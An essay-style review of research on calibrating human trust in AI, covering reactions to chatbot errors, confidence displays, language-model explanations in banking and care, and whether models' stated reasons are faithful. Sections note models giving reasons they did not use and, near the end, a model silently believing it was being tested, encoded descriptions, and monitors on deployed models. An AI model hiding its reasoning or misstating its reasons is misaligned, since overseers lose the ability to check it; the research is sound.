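*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) analysed users' responses to chatbots' mistakes and found that they varied with the kind of error. About 18% of responses to invented information expressed distrust, compared with 9% for other factual errors. Of the responses to bias, 40% treated it as minor and 19% as serious, so a bank could keep its customers' trust while treating some of them unfairly.

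*From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories, warns that one major failure can end trust in a machine permanently. It lists apologies, explanations, promises and compensation as ways to repair trust. The Danish psychologists reacted calmly to disagreements, which shows that trust can survive smaller problems, although none of them had seen the model harm a patient.

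An apology alone seems to achieve little. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment in which robots failed at a task and then apologised. People felt better about the interaction, but the apology only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. The share willing to let it try again was 90% after one failure and 63% after two. On tasks where the robot gave information, trust recovered more when it offered evidence, such as a photograph. People may react differently to hospital software, but the result makes sense, because an apology doesn't show that the error won't happen again.

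An explanation can repair trust by showing how far a problem extends. Suppose an alert misses a patient because a heart monitor has come loose. If staff learn the cause, they can keep trusting the alert for patients whose monitors are working. Without an explanation, they don't know which other patients it might miss, and may reasonably distrust it for everyone. The explanation has to give the real cause, since a plausible but false one would leave the fault in place.

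Naicker and colleagues recommend testing a system in "shadow mode" before staff use it. The software runs on real cases, but nobody acts on the results until the hospital has found and fixed the worst faults. They also advise telling staff about progress and repairs. After a failure, a hospital could withdraw the software, run the corrected version in shadow mode and then show staff how it performed. The Brisbane study did not test whether this would win back people who had already stopped looking.

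Restoring trust is only desirable if the system deserves it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for hiring, finance and legal tasks that keeps running estimates of the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. If estimated trust exceeds estimated trustworthiness by more than a set amount, the software treats the user as overtrusting and responds with a warning and a new prompt to the language model. Over 15 sessions, the researchers observed a corrected answer in six cases of overtrust, and the correction narrowed the gap in all six.

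Six cases are very few, and the gap between the user's trust and the estimated trustworthiness is hard to interpret. The estimate came from an observer's judgements, so a correction could narrow the gap by raising the estimate without making the user any more careful.

Small, visible errors may protect people from trusting AI too much. Clinicians in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* tried note-taking software, and one saw it describe a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't. Another thought it was good that the software was imperfect, because otherwise people would rely on it too much after ten or twenty sessions. But designers can hardly add errors on purpose, and a rare serious error might still catch people unprepared.

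### When less trust leads to better decisions

The aim is for people to accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. With only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
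| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| User A | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| User B | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| User C | 64 | 4 | 68 |

The number of correct decisions is 80, minus the right answers that the user rejects, plus the wrong answers that the user rejects. User A rejects 4 right answers and 12 wrong ones, which gives 88 correct decisions. User B rejects more wrong answers than A does, 16, but also rejects 20 right ones. That gives 76, fewer than the 80 that a user would get by accepting every answer. Less trust helps only if more than half of the answers a user rejects are wrong. For A the share is 12 out of 16, and for B it is 16 out of 36.

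User C knows that the AI is right 80% of the time and therefore accepts a random 80% of its answers. C makes the fewest correct decisions, yet would score as perfectly calibrated on a questionnaire that measured only overall trust, because C's level of trust matches the AI's accuracy.

The right amount of scepticism also changes when the AI improves. Suppose a new version is right in 95 cases out of 100, and A still rejects 5% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A would now make about 93 correct decisions, fewer than the 95 from accepting everything. The checking that helped with the old version has become slightly harmful, and A cannot notice this without seeing results. This calculation weights all mistakes equally, but a nurse might reasonably accept several false alarms to avoid missing one patient.

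### Methods for calibrating trust during use

Showing how confident an AI is in each answer could help users behave more like A than like B. But low confidence is a reason to check an answer rather than reject it, because on a yes-or-no question, even an answer correctly marked 55% certain is more likely to be right than wrong.

People first have to understand the display. Rollwagen and colleagues asked the shift planners on which day the forecast of absences was most uncertain. With the uncertainty band, they averaged 0.31 on a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right days. They averaged 0.94 when asked which days needed action. Many looked for the band's highest point instead of its widest, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. Those who understood the band didn't always find it useful, and one asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?"

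The Danish psychologists probably did better because they were comparing four treatments, so overlapping shapes meant the choice was unclear. They also had an obvious next step: spending longer on the case or taking it to the team. Because the psychologists wanted to save time, Kelly and colleagues suggest replacing the shapes with a traffic light. It would be green when the model narrows the choice to one treatment, amber when several remain possible and red when it can't offer any. Nobody has yet tested this with the clinic's staff.

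Even a display that people understand may not change what they do. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with an AI, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched their decision, though the quality of its explanations substantially altered this effect. The paper cites earlier research in which confidence scores made medical diagnoses more accurate, so the results vary between tasks.

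Users might learn to correct for an overconfident AI, as they would with a boastful colleague. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment, lasting about nine minutes, designed to test this. One version of the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence, and participants could succeed only by working out the pattern. Learning this way requires many cases and quick feedback, which few professionals get.

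Performance feedback shows people those results directly. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites earlier research in which seeing outcomes affected trust more than being able to interpret the model. But it describes three ways feedback can fail. People may not change their beliefs about the AI, may change them too little, or may change them but still rely on the AI as before.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system gave users a more accurate idea of its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. Similarly, showing the shift planners how last month's forecasts had turned out did not significantly change their trust. A system's average record may be too general to help with a particular decision.

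Some methods make people think harder about each case. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with an explanation before deciding. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an earlier study in which showing users the steps a language model had taken made them more critical, but also overloaded them and did not improve how well people and AI performed together. Becoming more critical may simply turn someone into user B.

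Feedback on a user's own decisions seems more promising than a general record. User B could learn that 20 of the 36 answers they rejected were right, and look through those cases for a pattern. The emergency doctors at Duke asked for something similar. A hospital could provide this feedback within weeks, because it usually finds out whether a patient had sepsis, but a bank might have to wait years to learn the outcome.

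## Whether explanations written by language models meet users' needs

Many complaints about explanations concern their form. The HIV clinicians saw variable names from a database, and a bank's business team could not follow SHAP plots. The head of an AI company interviewed for *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025), a study of the EU AI Act, calls tools like SHAP "too technical for most end-users". A language model can turn the numbers behind these explanations into a few plain sentences within seconds.

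Language models write explanations in two different situations. In the first, a separate model makes the prediction, SHAP calculates what each input contributed, and the language model only puts the numbers into words. Some banks already use language models this way. In the second, the language model produces the answer and then gives reasons for it, as when a doctor asks a chatbot why it suggested a diagnosis.

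### Where errors can enter

In the loan example, SHAP attributes −20 points to the applicant's 3 missed payments and −2 to income. The table shows how these numbers get from the bank's records to the applicant.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| The bank's model scores the applicant | Two of the 3 missed payments belong to somebody else |
| SHAP calculates the contributions | It compares the applicant with an unsuitable average |
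| Software selects the largest contributions | It drops a fact that would have made the reader suspicious |
| The language model writes the text | It says that income cost 20 points, or adds that the applicant is "struggling with debt" |
| The applicant reads the text | They conclude that one fewer missed payment would have been enough |

Only the fourth error is specific to explanations written by language models, since all the others can also occur in a chart. Anyone who has the SHAP values can catch it by comparing them with the text.

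If a language model decides on the loan itself, there are no such values to compare. It may refuse the loan and then write a paragraph about missed payments, but nothing guarantees that the paragraph describes what led to the refusal. The paragraph could read the same even if the applicant's postcode had decided the outcome. Having the model write out its reasoning before it answers doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites an experiment in which features researchers had planted in the input biased the model's written reasoning, so such reasoning does not always determine the answer.

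### What home-care staff wanted

The best argument for explanations written by language models is that users can ask follow-up questions. A loan officer who has read the main reasons for a decision may want to know what would happen if the applicant earned £40,000. Software that connects a language model to the bank's scoring model can run the new case and report the new score. It can then explain the same result to the applicant in simpler words or in another language. The language model has to run the scoring model to get the new score, because a guess would sound just as fluent and the officer might not be able to tell the difference.

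Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose Explanatory AI, an approach built on these abilities. It would tell users why a model's result makes sense in their own line of work, instead of showing how the model reached it.

The researchers interviewed and observed six nursing staff with different qualifications and language backgrounds during ordinary shifts in German home care. They also interviewed six AI experts from their own professional network. The researchers related what both groups said to five themes from the literature on explanation, such as how to communicate and how much detail to give, and then derived ten design principles.

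The nursing staff wanted systems that "talk like a human being, not like a manual". They preferred concrete examples from their own work and asked for videos and translation, since some colleagues were still learning German. They also wanted help wording and justifying their own records, which serve as evidence in audits. On busy shifts they had time only for the main point, but they would accept more detail on a quiet evening.

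None of the interviewees asked how an algorithm works. Meske and colleagues conclude that explanations meant to help these users understand should not aim for faithfulness to the algorithm, but the interviews, which covered care tasks, hardly support such a strong claim. Someone who asks for a video on how to apply a bandage wants nursing training. A nurse who disagreed with an AI's recommendation might well want to know what it was based on, as clinicians in other studies did.

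The researchers also noted that some staff felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation", even when they didn't fully understand the system's logic. Staff may therefore like such explanations, but a wrong one could easily mislead them.

The AI experts were more cautious. One warned that the further an explanation moves from the model's numbers, the harder it is to trace where the information came from. Meske and colleagues therefore distinguish five qualities an explanation may need: making sense to the reader, matching the evidence it is meant to represent, being factually true, agreeing with professional knowledge and supporting a responsible decision.

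An explanation can have most of these qualities and still be unfaithful. For example, software might recommend a lower dose of a drug because the patient's record shows a low weight, while the language model writes that the dose is lower because the patient has weak kidneys. The patient does have weak kidneys, and doctors do lower doses for that reason, so the explanation is plausible and medically sound. But if the recorded weight is a typing error, the explanation gives the nurse no reason to check it. Meske and colleagues would let an explanation leave out minor factors, but never give a reason that the underlying model did not use.

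They drew five example screens to illustrate their principles, but did not build a system or show the screens to users. They say they have no evidence that Explanatory AI improves understanding, trust calibration or decisions.

### Summaries for money mule analysts

Analysts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, already work with explanations of this kind. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's system for finding money mules, people whose accounts move criminal funds. A conventional model estimates each customer's risk from 280 inputs, and SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to the estimate. A language model receives the ten largest contributions and writes a short list of red flags with the evidence for each. Three full-time analysts then investigate the alerts.

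An earlier version showed SHAP charts, which the analysts found slow to interpret. The language model turned entries such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" into phrases such as "a sudden spike in inflows". The analysts said the summaries took less effort to read and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. They also valued warnings about non-financial signs "that we may not typically monitor".

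In the system's first month, analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to about 269. This is a large improvement for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much the summaries contributed, because the old rules differed from the new system in every other way too. The summaries may also have raised the confirmation rate without improving detection, since analysts could see them when deciding whether an alert was correct and could have been persuaded by the text.

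The bank tested the text separately. Independent evaluators scored three language models' summaries of 20 alerts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each summary.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fit with known mule behaviour | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usefulness for the analyst's report | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
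| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, the fastest and most accurate of the three models, although it often left out signals that an analyst would expect. The models' most common errors were exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of money coming in to money going out.

All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test can't show what the models would write about an innocent customer. The bank asks the language model for suspicious patterns that explain the risk score, but not for innocent explanations. If the alert were about the student who collected money from friends for a group holiday, the model would probably describe the nine payers and the transfer abroad without suggesting a holiday.

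One of the published summaries seems to contain a mistake. It states that "the entity has been around" for over 32 years and raises the possibility of an attempt to misuse established accounts. The customer's age is the model's most important input overall, so the 32 years may well be the person's age, not the accounts'. The customer turned out to be a money mule, but the same mistake about somebody else could make an ordinary account look suspicious.

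Zhang and colleagues collected the analysts' opinions in feedback sessions. They did not compare analysts who had summaries with analysts who had only the charts, so it is unclear whether the summaries saved time or helped anyone recognise a false alarm.

### How far models' stated reasons match their answers

When a language model explains its own answer, researchers can test whether the explanation helps to predict what the model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other AI models predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they reduced the number of wrong predictions by about a third.

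Stated reasons therefore contain information about a model, although many of its answers remain surprising. But a stated reason can help people predict a model's decisions without being what caused them. If a model refuses applicants because they live in poor postcodes but gives low income as the reason, the explanation will predict its decisions well as long as applicants from those postcodes also have low incomes. It will fail for a well-paid applicant from a poor postcode, who probably has the most cause to complain.

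*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used a more direct test, asking language models to edit a text so that their own decision would change, then checking whether it did. Larger models made more edits that worked. Prompting the models with rationales made the explanations more convincing, because the edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people would pick, but less faithful, because the edits changed the decision less often.

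The finding about model size may not help a hospital choose a product. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found that larger models gave better explanations within one family of openly available models, but it found no clear trend among commercial ones.

A model's statements about its own confidence are also unreliable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* found that rewording a task could change statements such as "I'm uncertain" even when the model's actual state stayed the same. A nurse should not treat "I'm fairly confident" in a chatbot's answer like a confidence level that a hospital has checked against results.

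All these tests have a weakness that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Suppose a model approves an applicant in 80% of runs. If a researcher runs it once before an edit and once after, the decision will differ 32% of the time even if the edit has no effect. Asking for an explanation can also make the answer less accurate, so a bank that tests a model without explanations and then switches them on is using a slightly different system from the one it tested. These problems make encouraging and discouraging results equally uncertain.

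### How fluent text affects reliance

Users can't run such experiments during a working day, so they must judge an explanation largely by reading it. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of non-experts found written accounts of SHAP values convincing. The accounts also helped people summarise the AI's decisions more accurately than charts alone did. But if people find nearly every account convincing, they will probably believe the wrong ones too.

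Meske and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Papenkordt and colleagues that compared numerical and verbal explanations. Numbers, such as a measure of certainty, could help people find the AI's errors. Verbal explanations made people rely on the AI more, with a risk of relying on it too much, and combining the two increased blind trust. If the same holds in a bank, adding a fluent paragraph to a confidence figure could undo the figure's benefit.

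Even an accurate explanation can mislead. Meske and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Xuan and colleagues, in which people read easily understood explanations and drew conclusions that the explanations did not contain. The refused applicant would make this mistake by assuming that addressing the main reason for the refusal is the quickest way to get a loan. A sentence stating what the explanation doesn't cover might help.

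Seeing a model give inconsistent explanations could make users more careful. A doctor who asks a chatbot twice why it suggested a diagnosis, and gets two incompatible reasons, learns that at least one of them is wrong. If the software saved the first reason and repeated it, she would not find this out, and the system would seem more reliable than it is. Matching reasons are still only weak evidence that the explanation is true, because a model can repeat the same false reason.

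Companies may also have little incentive to check explanations for false reasons. Some of the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed expected companies to adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy the EU AI Act. Language models make such explanations very easy to produce.

### What safeguards can catch

When a language model explains a prediction made by a separate model, software can check much of the explanation before anyone reads it. The last safeguard in the table also works when a language model explains its own answer.

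| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every number with the SHAP values | A contribution ten times too large | A correct number with the wrong meaning, such as a person's age taken for an account's |
| Link every claim to a piece of evidence | A claim with nothing behind it | An error in the evidence itself |
| Withhold whatever the software can't verify | An invented cause | An important fact that the text leaves out |
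| Have experts review a sample | One-sided or misleading wording | A rare error outside the sample |
| Change an input and run the model again | A stated reason that makes no difference | A hidden reason that nobody thinks of testing |

OCBC instructs its language model to mention only the ten inputs it receives, and experts review the summaries periodically. Meske and colleagues recommend withholding statements that cannot be verified by default and leaving high-risk cases to a person.

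Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, tested links between claims and evidence in their system, which explains why a payment's fraud score differs from those of similar earlier payments. Conventional software finds up to ten similar payments whose scores differ by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares their SHAP values and numbers each piece of evidence. The language model must cite these numbers in its explanation. A rule-based program then checks the format and citations, and returns a faulty explanation once for correction.

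The researchers ran the system three times on each of 300 simulated payments, and all 900 explanations passed. Without this procedure, the same language model used SHAP in only 53% of runs and never cited numbered evidence. The comparison is rather one-sided because nobody had told the unguided model to do either.

In one of their examples, a payment had a fraud score of 0.93. The unguided model compared it with payments that also scored about 0.93 and named the amount as the strongest sign of fraud. The guided system chose payments that scored 0.38 on average and found that the amount had raised their scores too. The difference came from the customer's averages over the previous day and week. The unguided explanation may have been faithful, but it gave the reasons for the high score, when the analyst had asked why the score differed from those of other payments. Checking each sentence against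 the SHAP values would not have revealed this mismatch.

Dou and Cao acknowledge that their program checks whether an explanation agrees with the evidence, not whether it makes business sense. No fraud analysts took part in their study. Links also help only readers who open them.

### Reading a model's internal activity

When a language model explains its own answer, readers usually have no independent record to check the explanation against. Researchers hope to get one from the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of language models trained for this at the AI company Anthropic. The first model describes a piece of activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that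 description alone. The pair scores better in training when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

The descriptions became more informative during training. They also helped investigators find cases in which Anthropic's model Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings.

However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a pair of models could in principle succeed by using words as a kind of code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a small model that suggests this is a real danger. One pair, which was started off with implausible descriptions, reconstructed the activity nearly as accurately as the normal version, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

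In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models. The company's researchers do not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

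These tools are for developers, and a doctor who uses a chatbot sees only its answer. A hospital can still test a stated reason without seeing inside the model. If the chatbot's answer gives the patient's age as the reason for recommending a scan, staff can change the age in a test record, ask the question 20 times with each version, and check whether the recommendation changes more often than it would by chance.
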